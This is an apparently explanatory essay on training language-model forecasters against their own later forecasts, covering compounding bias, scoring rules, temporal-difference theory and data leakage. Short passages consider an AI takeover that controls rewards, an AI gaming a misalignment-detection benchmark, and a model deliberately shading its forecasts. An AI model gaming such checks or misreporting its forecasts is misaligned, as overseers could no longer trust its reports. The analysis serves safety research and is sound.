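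A possible loss of control over the rewards in the distant future can affect today's forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, before the 30 years are up, someone else will take control and reward forecasts of 0% whatever happens. If the takeover is independent of the event, the average final target is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%. Training with squared error then moves today's forecast to 8%, even though the developers control every reward for years to come.

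The problem is worst when the question is whether AI systems will take over, because those systems would control the rewards if the answer were yes. If they rewarded forecasts of 0%, the highest-scoring forecast today would be 0% however great the danger, as it is for catastrophes that end the record.

Control can also fail less dramatically, when a measurement doesn't capture what it is meant to. Arun imagines asking an AI which technique will best detect misaligned models, then judging the answer on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The AI has reason to recommend a technique that does well on those models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

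Arun advises using the method mostly for events that developers confidently expect to resolve well before they could lose control. If an event resolves just before a takeover, rewards given soon afterward could still influence the last forecaster in the chain. The gap between the event's resolution and a possible loss of control should therefore be at least as long as the period over which future rewards influence the model. Developers could use the method to forecast measurable warning signs, such as the first failures of the safeguards that keep AI systems under control, provided these would appear early enough for developers to act on them and still give the reward.

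## How errors add up along a chain of revisions

Even if the developers keep control of the final reward and the event resolves, errors can enter at every link between today's forecast and the outcome. If each forecast in a yearly chain is half a percentage point above its average target, today's 30-year forecast is 15 points too high. In the running example, the forecast would be 25% instead of 10%, although the average gap between one forecast and the next is never more than half a point.

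### Errors made once and errors made at every link

Write q(t) for the right probability in year t and p(t) for the forecast. Suppose training brings each forecast to the average of its target plus a constant bias b. The last forecast, made in year 29, has the outcome as its target, so p(29) = q(29) + b. The forecast before it has p(29) as its target and adds a bias of its own:

p(28) = E[p(29)] + b = E[q(29)] + 2b = q(28) + 2b.

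The final step uses temporal consistency, which the right probabilities satisfy. Repeating the argument back to year 0 gives

p(0) = q(0) + 30b,

or q(0) + Nb for a chain of N links. If the bias varies from link to link, the shift is the sum of the biases. An honest forecaster early in the chain can't remove it. If this year's forecast is an accurate prediction of next year's, but the 29 later forecasts each add half a point, this year's is still 14.5 points too high.

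A forecaster could produce a bias of this size just by always rounding up to the next whole percent, which would add about half a point each time.

The formula works only if every forecast has room to move. With 360 monthly links, a bias of half a point per link would total 180 points, so the forecast would reach 100% and stop there. Whether the bias stays at half a point when the links get shorter depends on its source. Rounding adds the same amount per link, however short the links are. Bias from overreaction to news should shrink, because a month brings less news than a year, but perhaps not in proportion. Under the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their experiment, splitting a year's evidence into 12 equal pieces makes its total perceived strength 1.8 times as large.

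Other errors enter only once. Arun gives the example of a model that isn't good enough at forecasting elections. Suppose its last forecast before the vote is 5 points too high on average, and every earlier forecast accurately predicts the next one. Then every forecast in the chain is 5 points too high on average, whether the chain has 3 links or 360.

Random errors add up more slowly than a constant bias. Noise in individual readings mostly averages out if the developer trains on enough of them. But training can leave a different fixed error in the forecast at each distance from the deadline, making some forecasts too high and others too low. If these errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √30 = 2.7 points over 30 links and 9.5 points over 360.

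Independence is a generous assumption when a single model makes all the forecasts. If any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is

0.5 × √(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

For 30 links, a correlation of 0.1 gives 5.4 points and a correlation of 0.5 gives 10.8. At a correlation of 1, the errors are identical and the figure is 15 points again.

### A motive to shade the forecast

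A bias can also come from the model's preferences. Arun considers a model that values its reward but also prefers forecasts that lean in one direction, such as optimistic ones. If stating each forecast helps satisfy that preference, the model will skew every forecast in the chain. Arun says this bias compounds linearly if the model expects to be graded with a Brier score and exponentially if it expects a log score.

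To check this, add a bonus of c times p to the reward for forecasting p. Let q be the average value of the target T, including any shading in later forecasts. Under the Brier score, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − Var(T) + cp.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q + c/2. The shift of c/2 doesn't depend on the forecast, so N links add Nc/2. With c = 0.01, each link adds half a percentage point, as in the earlier example.

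Under the log score, the expected reward is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + cp.

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) + c = 0. Multiplying by p(1 − p) and rearranging gives

p = q + c p(1 − p).

When p is small, the shift is roughly cp, so each link multiplies the forecast by about 1 + c, which is the exponential growth Arun describes. The growth slows as p rises, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, and the forecast never reaches 100%.

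For equal c, the log score therefore produces the smaller shift at every link. Its shift is at most c/4, which is half the Brier shift. The next table starts from a right answer of 10% and assumes no evidence arrives before the outcome.

| Bonus c | Brier, one link | Brier, 30 links | Log, one link | Log, 30 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 25% | 10.1% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 11% | 70% |

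Evidence that arrives along the way reduces the log-score shift further, because p(1 − p) falls as forecasts move toward 0% or 100%, and the shading falls with it. If evidence arrives evenly over the 30 years, a bonus of 0.01 adds about 1.5 points to today's forecast instead of 3. The Brier shift doesn't depend on p, so evidence makes little difference to it until forecasts are too close to 100% to rise by the full shift.

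This doesn't prove that the log score is safer, because the same c may not create equally strong motives under both scores. The bonus is measured in units of score, and the two scores have different units. Even within the log score, measuring penalties in bits instead of natural logarithms makes them 1.44 times as large, so the same c shifts the forecast only 69% as much, although the honest forecast is the same.

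Moving a forecast slightly away from 10% is penalized more than five times as heavily under the log score as under the Brier score. For a model to shade its first forecast by the same half a percentage point under both scores, c would have to be 0.053 under the log score. Over 30 links without evidence, a motive of that strength would move the forecast from 10% to about 36%, compared with 25% under the Brier score. Arun is right about how the bias grows, but a developer would have to measure how much a model shades under each score to know which score is worse.

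### Does training remove the bias?

In response to the worry about compounding, Arun argues that a longer chain gives a bias more links where it can enter, but training also penalizes each biased forecast for differing from its target. Arun calls the process "quickly self-correcting."

The difference is there, but it is small compared with the ordinary revisions. On a question with a 10% chance, a bias of half a point a year has to show up against typical revisions of 5.5 points. The bias equals two standard errors of the average revision when

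n = 4 × 0.003 / 0.005² = 480 question-years.

This is the same amount of data as 16 questions followed for 30 years each. Forecasting more often doesn't change the number of questions needed. If B is the total bias over N links, the bias per link is B/N and the expected movement per link is 0.09/N, so the number of links needed is 4 × 0.09 × N/B². Dividing by the N links that each question supplies over its life gives 0.36/B² questions, which is 16 for a total bias of 15 points.

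| Time between forecasts | Bias per link | Typical revision | Links needed | Question-years needed | Total penalty for the bias, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04 points | 1.6 points | 5,760 | 480 | 0.00006 |
| One year | 0.5 points | 5.5 points | 480 | 480 | 0.00075 |
| Five years | 2.5 points | 12.2 points | 96 | 480 | 0.00375 |
| Thirty years | 15 points | 30 points | 16 | 480 | 0.0225 |

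The last column shows a disadvantage of short links, which is that they penalize bias less. The Brier penalty for a bias is its square, so splitting a 15-point bias equally across N links divides the total penalty by N. A model with this bias incurs a penalty of 0.0225 on each question if the developer scores it once against the outcome, but a total of 0.00075 if the developer scores it over 30 yearly comparisons.

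A penalty this small is hard to detect in training. Suppose one answer equals the average target and another is half a point higher. If yearly revisions followed a bell curve, the first answer would score better only about 52% of the time.

A developer with 1,000 independent questions can collect 480 question-years of data in about six months. If the revisions to those questions have a correlation of 0.01, getting the same amount of evidence takes about 5 years, and with a correlation of 0.1 it takes about 48. Smaller biases also take more data to detect. A total bias of 5 points takes 4,320 question-years, and the 1.5 points from the log-score example take 48,000. Training can therefore remove a large bias much more easily than the small bias that remains afterward.

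Arun's reply works best when the same bias affects every forecast. The developer can then combine revisions from questions at all distances from their deadlines, and a general correction of half a point removes all 15 points. If each distance has its own bias, the developer needs 480 question-years at each distance, or 14,400 in all.

Arun also lets the strength of the motive vary by question. A model might slightly raise the probability of good news and lower that of bad news, so a developer should sort the questions by whether "yes" would be good news before looking for drift.

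This kind of correction can completely miss an error that enters once. If a mistake survives until the last forecast and every earlier forecast predicts it accurately, no link before the last shows any error. Ignorance about the subject may instead fade as evidence comes in, as it did for the forecaster who said 5% instead of 10%.

If a developer relies on the incentive alone, without training, nothing corrects the shading. Arun accepts that even with training, the result depends on how strong the initial bias is and how efficiently training removes it.

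### When no setting of the model is right

So far, the forecaster could in principle have given the right answer in every situation, but real models can't always do this. For example, a program that bases its forecast only on the number of years left and the number of alarming news stories has to give the same forecast in any two situations that match on both counts, even if governments signed a treaty in only one of them. The error that remains under the model's best possible settings is called approximation error.

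Training on outcomes brings such a program to its best fit, but training on its own later forecasts may leave it with a larger error, because those targets also contain approximation error. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) gives a bound on how much larger. The paper studies a program that adds up fixed features of a situation, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and discounts later rewards by a factor α below 1 at each step.

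A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let ε be the error of the best fit and E the error after training on the next forecast, both measured as root-mean-square averages over the situations that the program meets. The program inherits the error in its targets, but the discount shrinks that error by a factor of α. This gives

E ≤ ε + αE, so E ≤ ε/(1 − α).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also cover methods that blend later forecasts with what actually happened. A setting λ controls the blend, from 0 (only the next forecast) to 1 (only actual results). The general limit is ε(1 − λα)/(1 − α), which equals ε when λ = 1. In a footnote to the journal article, they credit V. Papavassiliou with a tighter version, which is ε/√(1 − α²) when λ = 0.

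| Discount per link | Original limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 times the best-fit error | 2.3 times |
| 0.967 | 30 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 7.1 times |
| 0.999 | 1,000 times | 22 times |
| 1 | None | None |

A chain of forecasts has no discount, so α is 1 and the inequality reads E ≤ ε + E, which is true however large E is. This doesn't mean that the error will be large, only that the argument no longer limits it. (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy refer readers to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for undiscounted processes that come to an end, as a chain of forecasts does.)

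A developer could restore the limit by discounting anyway, but this would change what the program learns. With a discount factor of 0.967 a year, a correct 30-year forecast of 10% would become about 3.6%.

The result also requires the developer to train the program on situations about as often as they naturally occur. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the estimates can grow without limit if the developer samples situations in other proportions. They construct another example of such growth for a program that isn't a simple weighted sum, but they call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can fail in this way. Language models are neural networks, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

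The theorem also assumes that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) drops this assumption, which matters for forecasts that depend on a long history of events. It derives the same factor of 1/(1 − discount), so it doesn't help when there is no discount.

### Experiments with long chains

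*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measures how errors build up in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn reward. It uses a task called combination-lock, which has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The program loses one point per step, with no discount for later steps, so it has to learn how many steps remain from each state.

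One version trained each estimate toward the estimate one step later, and another toward the estimate 64 steps later. After 5 million rounds of training, the two matched their own targets about equally well. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true number of steps, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

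Judging a forecaster by how well each forecast matches the next can be misleading, because in this experiment the better and worse versions scored almost the same on that measure.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robots. In two of the tasks, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle by pressing buttons. Looking 25 steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 16% to 71% with 20 buttons, and from 16% to 36% with 24 buttons. Both versions scored zero when the arm had to arrange eight cubes. With only a million recorded steps, the one-step version did better on the 20-button puzzle, scoring 17% to the 25-step version's 0%.

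Longer steps also have drawbacks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length pieces of a record can make good and bad strategies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, point out that looking n steps ahead only divides the length of the chain by n. They propose estimating a long route by joining estimates for two shorter ones. If the program always splits the route in half, doubling the route's length adds only one level of estimates.

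Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested a version of this idea on the combination-lock task. With 2,048 states and steps of 64, an ordinary chain has 32 links, close to the 30 in a yearly forecast chain. Its estimates for long distances were wrong by an average of 9.1 steps, less than 1% of the distance. A chain of this length can therefore avoid large errors, at least on a task with no randomness. A monthly chain has 360 links, within the range Park and colleagues tested with one-step training.

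Splitting the route in half reduced the depth from 32 links to about 5 levels, but the worst-case error is still proportional to the number of pieces, because the full estimate depends on all of them. Jeon and Lee kept the error nearly constant as the task grew by training the short distances before the long ones that depended on them. When they used the same splits in no particular order, the error at 2,048 states was again 9.1 steps. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid in a maze, training the long distances first cut the success rate from 93% to 18%.

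A forecaster that learns from a live 30-year question has to train its forecasts in a bad order, earliest first. The target for today's forecast is next year's 29-year forecast, which will be used long before any outcome has corrected it. Training on questions that have already resolved, starting with the forecasts closest to the outcome, would avoid this.

The errors Jeon and Lee measured for the ordinary chain in combination-lock came from fitting one estimate to another, which a forecaster also does. A common explanation for accumulating error in reinforcement learning is that a program that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overrated, and then passes the overestimate back along the chain. This doesn't apply to forecasters, because they don't choose actions. Jeon and Lee note that it plays no role in combination-lock either, because the right action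 there is so much better than the wrong one.

The method of joining two halves is harder to carry over because it assumes that actions have predictable results. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, give an example where this assumption fails. A single action leads with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or to a place ten steps from it. The method finds both routes in the data and treats the short one as if the program could choose it. It gives a distance of 2 steps, when the correct figure under their discounted measure is 6.4, and more data doesn't correct the error. A forecaster with the same flaw would treat the luckiest course of events as certain. Chowdhury and colleagues fix the problem by adding back an ordinary one-step target, which averages over everything that might happen next.

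## Choosing how far ahead the training target should lie

If each forecast is trained on the one made a year later, bias can enter at many steps. A developer can reduce the number of steps by training today's forecast on the one the forecaster will make in five or ten years, or avoid bootstrapping altogether by waiting 30 years for the outcome. The target can also be a weighted mixture of later forecasts.

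A longer lookahead takes more time and makes the target noisier. On the 10% question, if evidence arrives evenly, the variance of a good target rises from 0.003 at one year to 0.03 at ten years and 0.09 at the outcome.

Developers can choose how far ahead the training target lies when their aim is to make the forecaster more skillful. Those using Arun's method for short-sighted models don't have this choice, because the method needs every target to arrive within about a month.

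### Mixing later forecasts

The usual mixture, which reinforcement learning researchers call the lambda method, gives each later forecast a little less weight than the one before it. In the version that Maystre and colleagues use, the target for a yes-or-no forecast made at time t is

z(t) = (1 − λ)[p(t+1) + λp(t+2) + … + λ^(T−t−1) p(T)] + λ^(T−t) y,

where p(T) is the last forecast before the outcome y. As before, λ runs from 0 (only the next forecast) to 1 (only the outcome). With λ = 0.9 in a 30-year chain, next year's forecast gets 10% of the weight, the following year's gets 9%, the one after that 8.1%, and so on, which leaves 4.7% for the outcome. Under temporal consistency, all of these have the same expected value today, so the honest forecast is still the best one.

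It is easier to calculate the targets backward from the outcome. The last forecast has y as its target, and every earlier target is

z(t) = λz(t+1) + (1 − λ)p(t+1).

Maystre and colleagues call λ/(1 − λ) the effective lookahead. It counts only the steps beyond the next forecast, so it is zero when λ is zero. The average distance from today's forecast to the target is 1/(1 − λ), or ten steps when λ is 0.9. With yearly forecasts over 30 years, the average is slightly shorter, at 9.6 years, because the target can't be later than the outcome.

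On an unresolved question, most of these forecasts don't exist yet. After five years, a developer using λ = 0.9 gives the first four later forecasts their usual weights and has to put the remaining 66% on the fifth. The average lookahead is then 4.1 years. The developer can recalculate the target each time a new forecast comes in.

Maystre and colleagues compared training on the mixture with training on the outcome alone in their text-classification experiments. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy after training on the outcome alone, followed by the accuracy after training on the mixture. A token is a word or part of a word.

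| Texts | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts, 23 topics | 30.5% → 33.7% | 65.5% → 68.3% | 81.1% → 81.8% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 27.7% → 33.4% | 40.1% → 44.7% | 89.0% → 88.5% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 63.5% → 64.7% | 74.7% → 75.7% | 94.4% → 94.9% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 80.0% → 81.4% | 92.6% → 93.0% | 94.8% → 95.0% |

The mixture helped most when the model had read only a few tokens, which is encouraging for forecasts made long before the outcome. In a related experiment that is closer to forecasting, a small language model read the beginning of a solution to a school math problem and predicted whether the final answer would be right. After reading only eight tokens, the version trained on the mixture could, almost 70% of the time, tell a solution that would succeed from one that would fail.

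These models had about 11,000 to 120,000 training examples, all with known answers. The best λ for full texts was between 0.80 and 0.98, which corresponds to looking about 5 to 50 tokens ahead. That distance ranged from 2% of a typical film review to 20% of a typical news article, so there is no obvious rule to apply to a 30-year question. Maystre and colleagues found the best values by trying several and checking the results on other texts with known labels, which a developer with only open questions can't do.

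### An example with 100 questions

A simple calculation shows what the choice of target depends on. Suppose a developer has 100 independent questions for which the right forecast is 10%, evidence arrives evenly over 30 years, and training moves today's forecast to the average of its 100 targets. Each step that trains a forecast on a later one adds half a percentage point of bias, and the final step, which trains on the outcome, adds none. Suppose also that the later forecasts have no sampling error, which is the error from training on a limited number of questions.

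With a lookahead of k years, the chain has 30/k links, and all but the last are bootstrapped. The mean squared error of today's forecast is

0.003k/100 + [0.005 × (30/k − 1)]².

The first term is the variance of the average target, and the second is the square of the total bias.

| Target for today's forecast | Total bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 1 year | 14.5 points | 0.00003 | 0.021 | 14.5 points |
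| Forecast in 5 years | 2.5 points | 0.00015 | 0.0008 | 2.8 points |
| Forecast in 10 years | 1 point | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 2.0 points |
| Forecast in 15 years | 0.5 points | 0.00045 | 0.0005 | 2.2 points |
| Outcome in 30 years | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 3.0 points |
| Mixture with λ = 0.9 | 1.5 points | 0.00016 | 0.0004 | 1.9 points |

The ten-year lookahead is the best of the single targets. The mixture does slightly better at a similar average distance because noise in the different forecasts partly cancels. (Its row assumes that later forecasts add bias in proportion to their weight, which makes it equivalent to 2.9 bootstrapped links.)

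The best lookahead depends on how much bias each bootstrapped link adds and how many questions there are. If each link added only a tenth of a point of bias, the best lookahead would be three years. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, there would be less noise and the best lookahead would be 15 years. A developer won't know the bias in advance, but in this example a lookahead that is too long adds much less error than one that is too short. The typical error is 3 points when the developer waits for the outcome and 14.5 points with yearly links.

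### Shortening the lookahead during training

The example has a fixed bias. In ordinary temporal-difference learning the later estimates improve with training, which changes the best lookahead over time. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, prove a limit on the error that shows how. In each round of training, their program receives n new histories from every situation and looks k steps ahead. Let Δ(t) be the largest error in any of its estimates after round t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

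Δ(t) ≤ [(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)] × √[3 ln(k/δ)/n] + γ^k Δ(t−1).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and each reward is between −1 and 1. The first term comes from chance variation in the rewards along the way, and it grows as the lookahead lengthens. The second term is the error left over from the previous round, which shrinks with a longer lookahead because the program relies less on its old estimates.

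Kearns and Singh plot this limit for 3,000 histories per situation, a discount of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, starting from an error of 1. After five rounds, the limit is 0.79 for a program that looks one step ahead and 0.68 for one that looks ten steps ahead. With many more rounds, the one-step limit falls to 0.48, while the ten-step limit stays at 0.68. The best plan is therefore to start with a long lookahead and shorten it as the estimates improve. In a small simulation of a process that moves around a ring of five positions, a shrinking lookahead did better than every fixed one they tried.

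Like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's limit, this one is not useful for a chain of forecasts, because the chain has no discount. The reasoning still applies to errors that training can remove. Links can be shortened later on if a biased forecaster's later forecasts improve over time, but long links remain preferable if the bias persists at every link.

This plan is hard to follow on an unresolved question because the targets arrive in the opposite order. The one-year target comes first, when the later forecasts have had the least training, and the ten-year target comes nine years after that. The developer can at least save every forecast with the evidence behind it, and train on it again whenever a more distant target becomes available. For questions that have already resolved, all the targets exist from the start.

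### When bootstrapping saves data

The 100-question example assumed that the later forecasts had no sampling error. If the developer also has only 100 questions for training the forecast at each later stage, sampling errors from every stage pass back to today's forecast. Their variances add up to 0.09/100 = 0.0009 regardless of the lookahead, so bootstrapping no longer reduces the noise but still adds bias.

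| Lookahead | Typical error, exact later forecasts | 1,000 questions at each later stage | 100 questions at each later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14.5 points | 14.5 points | 14.8 points |
| 5 years | 2.8 points | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 years | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 30 years (the outcome) | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

With 100 questions at each stage, training on the outcome is best. With 1,000 questions at each later stage, a target ten years ahead is again best, and works almost as well as it would if the later forecasts were exact. Bootstrapping therefore saves data only if the developer can train the later forecasts on more questions than the first one.

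Those extra questions can come from histories that began differently but later reached the same situation. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a company testing 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click on any version go to the same checkout page, where a few buy something. One way to rate a version is to count the sales it led to. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies the version's click rate by the fraction of all checkout visitors who buy, whichever version they came from.

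Suppose each page has 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 4% of those who click buy something. A page then produces two sales on average, and an estimate based on those sales alone is typically off by about 70%. Using the checkout records of all 5,000 people who clicked across all pages cuts the typical error to about 15%.

Cheikhi and Russo prove how much temporal-difference learning reduces squared error compared with training on outcomes. For a given starting situation, the reduction depends on the share of visits to each later situation that came from histories that had passed through the starting one. The average of these shares gives more weight to later situations that histories from this start visit often and where the next step is most uncertain. With plenty of data, this average equals the squared error from temporal-difference learning divided by the squared error from training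 on outcomes. If only a tenth of the relevant visits came from histories with this start, the squared error from temporal-difference learning is a tenth as large.

Maystre and colleagues adapt one of Cheikhi and Russo's examples to yes-or-no outcomes. A process passes through a series of layers, each with W possible states. From any state it is equally likely to move to any state in the next layer, and after the last layer the outcome is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Suppose each layer has ten states and there are 1,000 recorded histories. About 100 of them begin in any given state, so training on outcomes estimates that state's chance of a "yes" from 100 outcomes, with a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025. But the histories mix completely at the next layer, so bootstrapping can use all 1,000 outcomes, with a variance of 0.00025. In general, bootstrapping makes the squared error W times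 smaller.

Bootstrapping's advantage disappears if the histories never meet. Cheikhi and Russo simulated 20-step processes in which histories from different starting points stayed apart until a chosen step. The later the histories met, the less bootstrapping helped, and when they met only at the end, it gave the same estimates as training on observed outcomes.

Whether two histories meet also depends on how much of the past the forecaster considers. If its description of the checkout page includes which page the visitor came from, there are 100 separate checkout situations that share no data. If it leaves this out and the earlier page affects sales, the estimates will be biased. Similarly, ignoring how a treaty came about lets the forecaster learn from many other treaties, but it may bias the forecast, because a treaty that a government signed under pressure may be more likely to collapse.

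A language model that reads a question's whole history will almost never see the same history twice. It can share data between histories only by treating similar ones alike, and a model trained on outcomes can also do this. The theory covers programs that store a separate estimate for each situation, so we can't use it to predict how much a language model would gain from bootstrapping.

Sharing data is even more useful for comparing two choices, such as whether or not to adopt a policy. If the worlds with and without the policy soon reach the same situation, both forecasts use the same estimate from there on, and any error in it cancels when we subtract one forecast from the other. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the error in the difference depends on how soon the histories cross, even if the final outcome is much further away. In a simulation with five states per layer and up to 120 steps,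 temporal-difference learning had as little as a hundredth of the squared error of training on outcomes. But if the forecaster's description again leaves out something important, the comparison will miss any effect the policy still has after the two histories seem to have met.

### Building a 30-year chain in one year

In the extreme case, a developer who shares data across questions could train a whole 30-year chain in a single calendar year, with each link coming from a different question at a different stage. Demographers estimate life expectancy in the same way, by combining one year's death rates for people of every age instead of following a group of newborns for a century.

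The developer starts the year with questions that have 30 years left, 29 years left, and so on down to one, and saves the forecaster's answer to each. By the end of the year, the questions that began with one year left have resolved, and the developer trains the one-year forecasts on their outcomes. The questions that began with two years left now have one. The newly trained forecaster answers them again, and these answers become the targets for the two-year forecasts. After 30 such rounds, the correction from the resolved questions has reached the 30-year forecasts. The forecasts closest to the outcome are trained first, an order that Jeon and Lee's results support.

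With 100 questions at each of the 30 stages, one year supplies 3,000 question-years, the same number as following 100 questions for 30 years. If all the revisions are independent, today's forecast has a typical sampling error of 3 points either way under both methods. But the one-year chain is far more sensitive to news that affects many questions at once. If the revisions on any two questions in the same year have a correlation of 0.01, following 100 questions for 30 years gives a typical error of 4.2 points, because good and bad years tend to cancel. The one-year chain gives 16.7 points, because it in effect counts the same year's news 30 times.

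The method also requires older questions to resemble what the new one will be like when it reaches the same stage. If an older question with ten years left looks the same to the forecaster as the new one would with ten years left, both must have the same chance of ending in "yes". Otherwise, the chain of forecasts is consistent but gives the wrong answer for the new question, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

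Few questions meet this condition for transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). There are few obvious predecessors, such as electricity and computers, and nobody kept yearly probability forecasts of their effects. There are many questions about what AI will do by the end of next year, but they come from a period of very rapid progress. A question with a 2056 deadline will still be open in 2055, with one year left, only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. In that case, AI has probably met some serious obstacle, and a forecaster that learned about final years from today's questions would expect rapid progress long after it had stopped.

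Some links in the chain may still have good substitutes. A forecaster can use many cases unrelated to transformative AI to learn to predict whether a government will carry out a restriction it has announced, or whether a company will finish a data center on time. The developer could use such questions to train the links they resemble, but would have to train the other links on scarcer evidence or wait.

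### Training on the past

Historical questions avoid the wait, since a 30-year question from 1990 has already resolved and all the later forecasts used as its targets could exist today. But a modern language model has been trained on text containing the answers. If asked in 2026 for the forecast it would have made in 1990, it can give 0% or 100% for every year of the chain. Its forecasts would agree with one another and with the outcome, so it would score perfectly without learning anything about forecasting.

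Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told the models to use only information from before January 2023, then compared the models' scores on events they had probably read about with their scores on events too recent for them to know. The instruction removed 48% of the difference overall. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because famous events leave more traces in the training data.

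The recent questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared the models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek's average Brier penalty was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions from after both training periods, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't expose the problem either. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that kept to information from before the cutoff date almost 99% of the time, yet their scores benefited more from later knowledge than other models' scores did.

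A more reliable approach is to use a model that has never seen the later years. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small language models, each trained from scratch on data that stop at the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. These would suit a chain of yearly forecasts, because the 2014 model's forecast could be the training target for the 2013 model's, and so on. The series is too short for a 30-year question, but older text allows longer chains. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models whose cutoffs span 33 years, from 1913 to 1946.

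A larger example is talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measures how unlikely the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated events after the cutoff as less likely, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the effect leveled off. However, some later information had got into the training text. When asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws.

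The model is also weaker than an otherwise identical one that Levine and colleagues trained on the modern web, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. A historical chain might help a weak forecaster but do little for a much stronger one. A developer could instead use the historical models only to produce training targets for a strong modern model, but that model would still know how each question turned out.

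Even if a model has the right cutoff, present-day knowledge can enter through the dated evidence it needs for its later forecasts. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. Most results were about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Hindsight also affects the choice of questions. One dataset built from old news reports includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly specific.

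A developer can reduce this problem by using questions that people wrote down at the time, but few of these have long deadlines. Independent evidence is also scarce over such long periods, because only three 30-year periods fit between 1930 and 2026 without overlapping. The Second World War affected so much of the first period that thousands of questions from 1930 might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

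## What AI forecasters have learned from repeated forecasts on open questions

Developers have trained language models on many thousands of forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolved within weeks or months. Most of these models learn from outcomes, and some learn from market prices. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to forecast events using its own later forecasts as targets, so there is no direct evidence of how well bootstrapping works, even on questions that resolve soon.

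### Training on outcomes

*Future-as-Label* trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. The forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and the outcomes came a few days to several weeks later. A separate model read later news to decide each answer, and the developers discarded any question it couldn't settle with high confidence. They tested the trained model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

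| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 21.8 points | 0.243 | 17.3 points |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 22.9 points | 0.248 | 18.6 points |
| The same, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 10.4 points | 0.198 | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 19.1 points | 0.226 | 17.0 points |

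Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model was almost useless. Taking the median of seven forecasts barely helped, which suggests most of its error was the same in every run. Training on outcomes removed much of that shared error. But on the Metaculus questions, the trained model's probabilities still differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 10 percentage points. An error that large would equal the whole forecast in the running example.

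*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026 by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a similar experiment. Mantic used a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines to train the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain equals 0.072 bits per question, more than twice the expected penalty for saying 5% when the right probability is 10%.

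Mantic's model generates several scenarios, gives each a weight and specifies when the event would happen in each one. A tool then combines these into the probability that the event happens before the deadline. Without this tool and Mantic's background research, training raised the score by 3 points instead of 7.

This format would suit a 30-year question because one answer gives a probability for every deadline. A forecaster that gave an event a 10% chance of happening within 30 years would also give its chance of happening in the first year. A developer with many such questions could check the first-year probabilities after a year, although this would reveal little about the later ones.

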